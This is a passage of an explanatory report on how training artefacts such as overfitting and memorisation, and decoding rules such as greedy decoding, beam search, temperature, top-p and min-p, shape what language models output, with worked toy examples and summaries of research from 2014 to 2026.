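# How decoding and training artefacts such as overfitting shape what language models say

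## How a model is trained and how its words are chosen

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Two separate procedures, training and decoding, determine each word they produce. During training, a computer adjusts the network's numbers until its probabilities fit a huge body of text. During decoding, a program uses a fairly simple rule to pick one piece of text from those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process.

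Language models show behaviours that nobody designed. They can repeat a sentence endlessly, recite passages from their training text, give many users nearly the same answer, overuse a few words, or insert a stray foreign word into English prose. These behaviours can come from training, the decoding rule, or a combination of the two. Knowing the cause is useful because retraining a large model is expensive, while changing a decoding rule often means changing one number.

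### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of open models that have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, except for the smallest model, built for phones, which has 64,256.

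For a given context, the network computes one number per token in the vocabulary. This raw score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only the gaps between logits matter: adding 10 to all of them changes nothing, and a gap of 0.5 between two tokens always makes one of them about 1.65 times as probable as the other. The result is the next-token distribution.

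For example, given the context "The soup was" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens, a network might assign "hot" a logit of 2.0, "cold" 1.5, "thin" 0.5 and "loud" −1.0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.532, 0.323, 0.119 and 0.026. The entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out the distribution is. Here it is 1.05, compared with 1.39 if all four tokens were equally probable and 0 if one were certain.

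Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the context and the network completely determine the logits, so chance enters only when a decoding rule draws a token. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens.

### What one training step does

Training text supplies its own answers. The computer shows the network the start of a passage, looks at the probability it gives to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

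L = −ln p(correct token)

If the passage reads "The soup was cold", the loss on "cold" is −ln 0.323, or 1.13. The loss would be zero if the model had given "cold" a probability of 1, and very large if that probability had been close to zero.

The next thing the computer needs is the gradient, which tells it how the loss would change if each number moved a little. For the logits it has a very simple form, which Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use to compare training methods:

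∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. The gradient for "cold" is therefore 0.323 − 1 = −0.677, and the gradients for "hot", "thin" and "loud" equal their probabilities, 0.532, 0.119 and 0.026. Gradient descent moves each number against its gradient. The logit of the correct token goes up, and the others go down in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, so the logit of the most probable wrong token falls most. If the logits themselves moved by a tenth of the gradient, the probability of "cold" would rise from 0.323 to 0.348 and that of "hot" would fall from 0.532 to 0.508.

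In a real network, training changes the logits only indirectly, by adjusting the network's internal numbers, or parameters. The computer works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter affected the loss, then shifts all of them slightly. It does this for one batch of passages at a time. Since the same parameters serve every context, a step that makes "cold" more likely after "The soup was" also shifts predictions about tea, weather and perhaps things with no visible connection to soup.

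These side effects can be large. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) compared methods for writing new facts into a finished model, using 3,000 deliberately false facts on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. With two earlier methods based on fine-tuning, the model learned over 99% of the new answers. But these methods scored below 2 out of 100 on keeping the model's old predictions for unrelated prompts. A loss that also penalised changes to the rest of the distribution raised that score to about 45, less than half of what the untouched model would get.

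A single passage keeps pushing the model towards "cold", because the gradient pᵢ − yᵢ reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Other text counters this push. If "hot" follows in 53 of every 100 similar passages, the pushes cancel on average when its probability is 0.53. Training on varied data therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the real frequencies, while repeating the same passage pushes the model towards certainty about the next word.

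During this kind of training, the context is always genuine text, never the model's own output. When the model generates text, each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next, so an odd choice early on can change everything after it.

### Three stages of training

Developers normally train a chatbot in three stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first, pre-training, as giving a model its broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further, usually with the same cross-entropy loss, on a smaller set of chosen examples such as questions with good answers. In the third, preference training, people or a model of their judgements score whole answers, rather than checking each token against a single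 correct one. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely, which can also narrow the range of answers the model gives. A related method takes its score from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

The training stages differ greatly in size. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on about 330 billion, roughly a fiftieth as many. In between came 1.9 trillion tokens of "mid-training" on more carefully selected text, a step that many developers now add. The order of the stages can also vary. For this model, the developers trained separate copies on rewards in five areas, merged them, and fine-tuned the result last. All these stages change the model's behaviour by changing its next-token distribution, not by choosing tokens from it.

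### How a rule picks the token

The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token:

next token = argmaxᵢ pᵢ

In the example, greedy decoding picks "hot" every time. It compares only the probabilities of the next token, so it can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose the most probable token after "hot" has a probability of 0.40 and the most probable one after "cold" has 0.90. The two-token text starting with "hot" then has a probability of 0.532 × 0.40 = 0.213, and the one starting with "cold" has 0.323 × 0.90 = 0.291.

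Beam search tries to catch such cases. It looks for the whole text with the highest probability,

argmax over x₁ … xₙ of Πₜ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

by keeping a fixed number of the best partial texts, say two. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token and again keeps the best two. With two beams it would find the "cold" text that greedy decoding missed. A product of probabilities shrinks with every added token, which favours short texts, so implementations often divide the logarithm of the probability by some power of the length. Beam search is still an approximation, because a text it dropped early might have come out ahead later.

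Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of searching for the best text. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. "Hot" is the most probable token, but sampling picks a different one 47% of the time.

Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. It divides every logit by a number T:

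pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, the ratio of "hot" to "cold" is squared, from 1.65 to 2.72, and the four probabilities become 0.704, 0.259, 0.035 and 0.002. At T = 2, the distribution flattens. The ranking of the tokens never changes. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and software generally treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

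However low the temperature, "loud" keeps some chance, and small chances add up. At its original 2.6%, a text with a hundred such positions would contain at least one word like "loud" with a probability of about 93%. Truncation removes such tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps as many as it takes to reach a chosen share of the probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced top-p and defined the set it keeps as the smallest set S for which

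Σ pᵢ over i in S ≥ p

Top-k and top-p both then divide each kept token's probability by the total for all the kept tokens, so that the probabilities again add up to one. With a top-p of 0.8, "hot" alone (0.532) is not enough, but "hot" and "cold" together reach 0.855. The rule drops the other two tokens, and the probabilities become 0.622 and 0.378. Top-p was invented so that the number of tokens kept would depend on the context. If the model gives one token 95%, a top-p of 0.8 keeps only that token, while a top-k of 3 also keeps two improbable ones.

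| Token | Logit | Plain sampling | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.8 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2.0 | 0.532 | 0.704 | 0.404 | 0.547 | 0.622 | 1 |
| cold | 1.5 | 0.323 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0 |
| thin | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.191 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| loud | −1.0 | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Software can combine these rules, and the order in which it applies them affects the result. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.7, applying temperature first, as is usual, gives "hot" a probability of 0.704. That passes the threshold alone, so "hot" is always chosen. If truncation comes first, two tokens survive and "hot" ends up with a probability of 0.731, so the other token is chosen about a quarter of the time.

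### How a small lean becomes a fixed habit

Over a thousand runs of the soup prompt, plain sampling from the toy model produces "hot" about 532 times, while greedy decoding produces it every time. A reader who saw only the greedy output could not tell whether the model gave "hot" a probability of 53% or 99%.

The change can also be abrupt. If we repeat the small training step from before, always with "cold" as the correct answer, "hot" still leads after four steps, by 0.439 to 0.420. After the fifth, "cold" leads by 0.443 to 0.419. Someone sampling from these two versions would need thousands of answers to notice the difference, but with greedy decoding every answer changes from "hot" to "cold". A slight imbalance in the training data can therefore determine the answer every user sees under greedy decoding, even if it barely changes the probabilities.

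In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random digit between 0 and 9, using separate conversations so that no answer could influence the next. At a temperature of 0, the answer was 7 every time. It was 7 about 70% of the time at the default temperature of 0.7, and still about 40% of the time at 1.5, where an even draw would give 10%. The decoding rule explains why a strong bias towards 7 became a fixed answer at temperature 0, but it doesn't explain the bias itself, which persisted well above the default temperature.

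Greedy decoding does not amplify everything this much. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, write short stories about people in 60 occupations. Women were 78.6% of the main characters with plain sampling and 81.7% with greedy decoding. The difference may be small partly because greedy decoding fixes the answer to each prompt separately. A prompt that yields women 80% of the time goes to 100%, one that yields them 40% of the time goes to zero, and such shifts largely cancel in the total. A story also involves many word choices before its first "she" or "he", and the most likely word at each point need not lead to the more likely gender. The jump from 53% to 100% is a safe prediction for a single token after a single context, but the effect on a trait of longer texts has to be measured.

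Under sampling, each answer a chatbot gives is one draw from a probability distribution. A single strange answer shows that the answer was possible, but very little about how common it is. Three identical answers show little more, since the toy model gives "hot" three times in a row in 15% of attempts. Even a large sample of answers reflects the combined effect of the model's distribution and any changes the decoding rule made to it.

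Researchers who have the model's parameters can sometimes calculate how likely an answer is without sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random number and computed the exact probability of each answer by multiplying the token probabilities for each way of writing it and adding the results. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from one model. The most common number made up 58.7% of the sample and had a calculated probability of 57.9%. This method works for a number between 1 and 30, but not for an essay, because no one can list every possible essay.

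### Overfitting, memorisation and training artefacts

To check whether a model has learned something general, developers hold back some text from training and measure the loss on it as well. At first, both the training loss and the held-out loss fall. The model is overfitting once the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, which means that it fits its training examples more closely but predicts new text less well. This is to be expected when the same passages are repeated many times, because the gradient keeps pushing the model towards certainty about them.

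*FictionalQA* (2025) shows the pattern in a controlled setting. It fine-tuned models on a mix of ordinary web text and invented documents, with the invented documents shown repeatedly. The held-out loss fell and then rose, and with enough repetition the strongest models could complete all of the training documents word for word. Before fine-tuning they could complete almost none, so the ability came from the repetition.

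When a model completes a training text word for word, it has memorised that text. People often equate memorisation with overfitting, and the two do appear together in some experiments. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) followed a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model's training and held-out losses fell together at first, then diverged at about the time it began to copy training text in its output. Stopping training then would have prevented most of the copying.

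Models can memorise text without overfitting. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) sums up earlier findings by calling overfitting a sufficient but not a necessary condition for memorisation, since large models reproduce some passages even when developers have removed duplicates from the training text and the held-out loss is still falling. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation of some strings had typically begun before the held-out loss reached its lowest point, so stopping training at that point would not have avoided it. The amount of memorisation found also depends on how it is measured. With more training data, the number of memorised strings rose when a string counted as memorised if its loss fell below a fixed threshold, but fell when the threshold was based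 on how well a model could predict the string from general learning alone.

Overfitting describes a model's average performance on new text, while memorisation concerns particular passages. A model can perform very well on average and still reproduce a licence agreement word for word.

In this report, a training artefact is any unintended regularity in a model's output that comes from an accident of the training data, the objective or the reward. Overfitting can produce one, and so can a thousand copies of the same web page in the training data, or human raters who happen to like a certain turn of phrase.

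Of the models Ansari tested on choosing random numbers, 15 had both a usable base version and a version further trained to follow instructions. Asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of roughly one in thirty, as an even choice would. The instruction-trained version gave it a probability of 0.9996. The later training made the choice less even in all 15 pairs, though the favourite number differed between models. It also made the models avoid multiples of ten, which the base models did not do and which nobody would set out to teach. It would be wrong to call this overfitting without a held-out loss that shows it, and the answer 17 is not a memorised passage.

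The decoding rule had little effect either. Adding top-p truncation at 0.95 typically moved only another 3.5% of the probability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such a preference can be hard to remove. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, the model in its main test gave 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. A decoding rule that only blocked 42 would probably also have produced a new favourite.

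## Why the most probable text reads badly, 2014 to 2020

Early researchers in neural machine translation assumed that if a model gave good translations high probabilities, its most probable translation should be the best one, and a more thorough search for it should improve the output. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) stated their goal as finding the most probable translation. They trained networks at Google on 12 million English–French sentence pairs, then used beam search to look for the most likely French version of each new sentence.

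Their results supported the belief. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Five networks combined scored 33.00 with a beam of one (greedy decoding), 34.50 with a beam of two and 34.81 with a beam of twelve. An older system built on tables of translated phrases scored 33.30.

### Wider searches, worse translations

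When researchers widened the beam further, neural translations often got worse. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested a range of beam widths on eight language pairs. In older phrase-based systems, a wider beam usually found translations that were both more probable and better, though the gains got smaller. In the neural systems, quality peaked and then fell in almost every case. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian.

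Wider beams lowered quality mainly by producing shorter translations. Dividing each translation's score by its length helped, and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for nearly all language pairs, but quality still dropped at larger widths. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) called this problem the "beam search curse".

Murray and Chiang, in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000, and its score fell by more than 20 BLEU points. The output had less than a third as many words as the correct translations, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. Adding a fixed bonus to the score for every word, tuned for that beam width, recovered 22 points.

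Even a beam of 1,000 only approximates the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact one. They could not list every candidate, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. But adding tokens to a text can never raise its probability, so their program started with the translation that beam search had found and abandoned any partial translation once its probability fell below that of the best complete one so far. This left few enough candidates to search completely, though the search was too slow for practical use.

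In a test on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them, consisting only of the token that marks the end of the text. The BLEU score was 29.3 for greedy decoding, 30.3 for a beam of ten and 2.1 for exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. Larger and better models had the problem less often, but even for the strongest one in the comparison, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

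In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) describe an example that helps to explain how this can happen. They gave a Chinese–English translation system a headline about a bomb in a Thai tourist area. The empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of only about 1 in 15,000, because the probability was divided among many ways of wording the same news. Sampling from this model would produce an empty translation about once in 2,700 attempts, but a perfect search for the most probable text would produce an empty translation every time.

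Long sentences are affected most, because the probability of any one full translation falls faster with length than the probability of stopping immediately. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the empty translation was the most probable output for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

### Search errors and model errors

A system like this can go wrong in two ways. In a search error, the decoding rule fails to find the model's most probable text. In a model error, the model assigns a higher probability to a worse text than to a better one. The 2014 belief implied that removing search errors could only help.

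Using exact search, Stahlberg and Byrne found that greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of sentences, and a beam of ten missed it for 57.7%. A beam of 100 took ten times as long and still missed it for 53.6%. These misses kept the output readable by hiding a model error that exact search exposed. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", and called this highly unsatisfactory.

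They also tested whether the model error was limited to empty texts. When they required every translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, many outputs were close to the minimum length, so the model favoured short texts in general. But when they forced exact search to produce a translation of the same length as the beam search output, it matched beam search, with a BLEU of 37.0 on the sentences that were quick enough to test. With the length of the human translation, it reached 37.9. High probability was therefore still a good guide when comparing texts of the same length, but not when comparing texts of different lengths.

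### Loops and gibberish in open-ended text

In the paper that introduced top-p sampling, Holtzman and colleagues studied open-ended writing, such as stories and articles, which can continue in many more ways than a translation that has to follow its source. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They prompted it with the openings of web pages it had not seen in training, each up to 40 tokens long. With each decoding rule, it wrote 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens.

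Beam search produced repetitive loops. When a model used it to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the output named a Mexican university and then repeated the name to the end of the text. Plain sampling avoided the loop but produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who said "Lunch, marge." With beams of 64 or more, the model ended this story immediately, as the translation systems had.

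To compare the rules, the researchers measured perplexity, which expresses how predictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. If the model gives every token of a text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" also counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row. A third measure, HUSE, combines human judgements with the model's probabilities, and is higher when a classifier is worse at telling the output from human writing.

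| Text | Perplexity | Ends in repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
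| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, meaning the model gave each token a typical probability of about 67%, compared with about 8% for human text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while people regularly choose words to which the model gives a low probability. Nearly three quarters of the greedy texts ended in a loop, partly because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability the model gives it. Later research traced this effect partly to training.

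Plain sampling had the opposite problem. Its perplexity of 22.73 was almost twice that of human text. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail" of the next-token distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get too much probability. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token text will contain about ten tokens from it, and after each one the model has to continue from text unlike anything it saw in training. Top-p sampling, which cuts off the tail, came close to human text on both perplexity and repetition.

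The evidence for top-p over other truncation methods is weaker than the evidence against greedy decoding. Top-k with k = 640 did almost as well on every measure. Top-p and top-k also both scored close to zero on HUSE at first, because they give most tokens a probability of exactly zero. The researchers therefore mixed 10% of the original distribution back in, and the HUSE scores come from these modified versions.

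Holtzman and colleagues also asked why human text isn't the most probable text. They suggested that this is a basic property of language, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. On their reading, these maxims lead people to avoid stating the obvious, so nobody has a reason to write a text in which every word is predictable. They expected that larger models trained in the same way would not solve the problem.

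### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) show the same gap between probable and normal sequences in a much simpler case, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³.

If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, yet nobody who tossed the coin would ever see it. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, and is 11 million times less likely than all heads. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. The chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads is about 97%.

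Information theory describes the sequences that do turn up as the typical set. If H is the entropy per toss, a sequence of n tosses is typical when

| −(1/n) ln p(x₁ … xₙ) − H | < ε

for some small ε. In words, its average surprise per toss is close to the average for the coin. As n grows, almost all the probability falls within this set. The coin's entropy is 0.673, while the average surprise in the all-heads sequence is only 0.511, so that sequence lies outside the set for any small ε.

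Greedy decoding from a perfect model of this coin would produce 100 heads. This is the most probable sequence, so there is no search error, and there is no model error either. Its perplexity would be 1.67, compared with about 1.96 for real tosses. Greedy decoding should therefore give a lower perplexity than human text even with a perfect language model, and Grice's maxims aren't needed to explain the difference. Plain samples from a perfect model, however, would have the same perplexity as human text, so the gap between 22.73 for GPT-2's samples and 12.38 for human text is evidence of a fault in GPT-2's probabilities.

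In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) applied this reasoning to translation. They argued that researchers had been judging whole models by their modes, meaning their most probable outputs. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence by plain sampling, from systems that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text similar to the training data, the samples included an empty translation for only 7% to 29% of sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, an average of 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. The samples were also close in length to human translations, while beam search output was usually shorter.

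The probability was spread very thinly across possible translations. For Nepali and Sinhala text from outside the training domain, all the different translations in 1,000 samples together accounted for less than 1% of the probability. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode of such a distribution, its single most probable translation, is close to arbitrary, and that its faults are weak evidence of what the model has learned.

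This did not make plain sampling a good way to translate. On METEOR, a score similar to BLEU, single samples from outside the training data averaged 22.4, against 28.6 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz proposed using the samples as a group instead, with a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It draws S translations y₁ … y_S and picks the candidate h that is most similar to the rest on average:

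chosen text = argmax over h of (1/S) Σₛ u(yₛ, h)

where u measures similarity. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it loses even if it is the most probable. With 30 samples, this method scored 26.0 for Nepali and Sinhala, where beam search scored 24.3. For German it scored 34.4, below beam search at 37.1.

The typicality argument explains why the most probable text is unusual, but an unusual text need not be bad. Yoshida and colleagues describe an imaginary collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical story has about ten misspellings, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. For this kind of noise, searching for the most probable text gives better results than sampling.

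### What high-probability search does well

Beam search with a narrow beam gave good translations for years, and the typicality argument alone doesn't explain why. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, proposed that the narrowness itself improves the text. A narrow beam drops any partial text that includes a very improbable word. In the texts that remain, surprise is spread fairly evenly from word to word, which people prefer according to a theory in cognitive science.

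An empty translation is extremely uneven, because all its surprise falls on one token. To test the idea, the researchers added a penalty for uneven or very surprising steps. One version scores a text as

ln p(text) − λ Σₜ uₜ²

where uₜ = −ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the surprise at step t and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the Thai headline example, the empty translation has a single surprise of 7.91, which squares to 62.6. The twelve-token translation has a total surprise of 9.60. Spread evenly, that is 0.8 per token, and the squares add up to only 7.7. With λ = 0.1, the full translation wins by −10.4 to −14.2.

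The penalties worked on English–French translation. Without them, BLEU fell from 36.42 with a beam of 5 to 14.66 with a beam of 500, but with them it stayed at about 36 even with the widest beam. This is good evidence that very surprising steps cause the failure in translation, but the explanation doesn't carry over well to open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that surprise varies much more from word to word in human text than in text from beam search, and a repetitive loop is bad writing even though its surprise varies very little.

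Yoshida and colleagues defended the mode more directly, arguing that even a perfectly trained model can have a terrible mode if its training data contains a little noise of the wrong kind. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small share ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead, such as an empty one. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad text has a probability of ε/10. A bad text becomes the mode once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so one bad example in a trillion is far more than enough. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, ε would have to exceed one third.

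On this account, the empty translation is a training artefact that most decoding rules never reveal. The account also fits the pattern of failures. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the other prompts asked for a fact with a single answer. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions fine-tuned on data that always contained a full response.

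If a few bad texts are more probable than the good ones, excluding them should help. When the researchers fixed the output length, testing lengths up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent if the length left room for a sentence. For LLaMA-7B, they added a classifier that steered beam search towards answers that a separate model scored highly. Human raters preferred the steered answers 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search answers 30.5%. But the classifier favoured good answers in general, not just answers that weren't empty or repetitive, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from excluding the bad texts.

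Yoshida later accepted in a thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution. The remaining disagreement with Eikema and Aziz is about whether the mode, the single most probable output, is worth trying to make usable.

### Where greedy decoding still works

Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the mode is the right choice when every answer except an exact match is equally worthless. That condition nearly holds for a sum or a factual question, but not at all for a story.

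Tests on newer models broadly fit this. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared decoding rules on the base version of Meta's Llama 2 7B. For German–English translation, BLEU was 28.8 with greedy decoding, 30.1 with beam search and 22.7 with top-p. Greedy decoding also beat top-p on code, school mathematics and summaries. Top-p did better at continuing news articles, scoring 95 out of 100 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, while greedy decoding scored 40.

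Greedy decoding was rarely the very best rule, even on tasks with one right answer. On the mathematics problems, sampling at a temperature tuned for the task scored 16.3%, compared with 13.9% for greedy decoding. The choice of decoding rule mattered less for the chat version of the model, whose next-token distributions were much less spread out. On the news articles, the gap between greedy decoding and top-p shrank from 55 points to 18.

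Greedy decoding and narrow beam search remain in use. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes beam search as common practice in translation, including with large language models. For mathematics, using moderate sampling instead of greedy decoding can make almost no difference. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much five models gained from reasoning step by step on 500 competition problems. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of decoding greedily changed the average gain by less than one point.

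Even when a problem has a correct final answer, greedy decoding can fail if the model has to write a long text to reach it. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compared greedy and sampled scores for two models on mathematics problems. The scores differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math, which writes fairly short solutions. They differed by 12 to 18 points for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which can reason for tens of thousands of tokens, because the model repeated itself endlessly under greedy decoding.

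Greedy decoding can also leave a task unanswered. *Scrouting* (2026) tested an agent that looks for the relevant files in a code repository. Over 450 tasks, the agent scored 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with a single sample at a temperature of 0.9. It submitted a result 21% of the time with greedy decoding and 72% of the time with sampling. The results it submitted were somewhat better with greedy decoding, but not nearly enough to make up for the missing ones.

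## Sampling rules and who sets them, 2018 to 2026

Top-k and top-p sampling remove the least probable tokens before drawing one at random. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers and hobbyists proposed several other ways to choose which tokens to remove, along with penalties that discourage repetition. Anyone who runs an open model can still choose among these methods, but users of the largest commercial models often can't, because the companies have begun to fix the settings.

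### Where to cut

Suppose a model chooses among six possible tokens at each step. After "In the box she found a", its distribution is fairly flat: "ring" has a probability of 0.26, "letter" 0.20, "key" 0.18, "map" 0.15, "knife" 0.12 and "coin" 0.09. After "Once upon a", it is sharply peaked: "time" has 0.92, "midnight" 0.04, "summer" 0.02, "hill" 0.01, "Tuesday" 0.006 and "spoon" 0.004. A good sampling rule should leave plenty of choice in the first case and very little in the second.

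Later papers credit top-k sampling to Angela Fan, Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin's 2018 work on story generation. With k = 3, top-k excludes "map", "knife" and "coin" in the first case, though all three are sensible. Top-p at 0.9 keeps five tokens in the first case and one in the second.

Locally typical sampling applies the idea of the typical set, familiar from the biased coin, to each single token. It computes the entropy H of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how far their surprise lies from it:

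distance of token i = | −ln pᵢ − H |

It then keeps the closest tokens until they reach a chosen share of the probability. In the flat case, H is 1.74 and the closest tokens are "key" (surprise 1.71), "letter" (1.61) and "map" (1.90). If the chosen share is 0.5, the rule stops there and excludes "ring", the most probable token. Unlike the other rules here, it can do this, an oddity that Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) note in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. In the peaked case, H is 0.38 and the closest token is "time" (0.08), which is the only one the rule keeps.

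Min-p, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, compares every token with the leader. It keeps token i if

pᵢ ≥ p_base × p_max

where p_max is the probability of the most probable token and p_base is a setting, usually 0.05 to 0.1. With p_base at 0.1, the threshold is 0.026 in the flat case, which all six tokens pass, and 0.092 in the peaked case, which only "time" passes.

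| Rule | After "In the box she found a" | After "Once upon a" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | ring 0.41, letter 0.31, key 0.28 | time 0.94, midnight 0.04, summer 0.02 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | ring 0.29, letter 0.22, key 0.20, map 0.16, knife 0.13 | time 1 |
| Locally typical, share 0.5 | letter 0.38, key 0.34, map 0.28 | time 1 |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.1 | all six, unchanged | time 1 |

Top-p and min-p differ most at high temperatures. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model gives "light" a 98.3% probability of being the next word in a sentence about rainbows. A temperature of 3 lowers that to 34.4%. Top-p then raises it only to 38.2%, because reaching its 90% threshold means keeping many unlikely tokens. Min-p keeps only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%). In a less certain context, a battle scene, top-p also left more words to choose from at a temperature of 3, keeping about 90%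 of the probability while min-p kept about 65%, although the paper presents min-p as increasing variety there.

### Why cutting works at all

Finlayson and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for the success of truncation. Let p*ᵢ be the true probability of token i, meaning how often it follows this context in the kind of text the model learned from, and let pᵢ be the model's estimate. The proof assumes that the model never underestimates any token too badly:

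ln p*ᵢ − ln pᵢ ≤ δ, which means pᵢ ≥ p*ᵢ e^(−δ)
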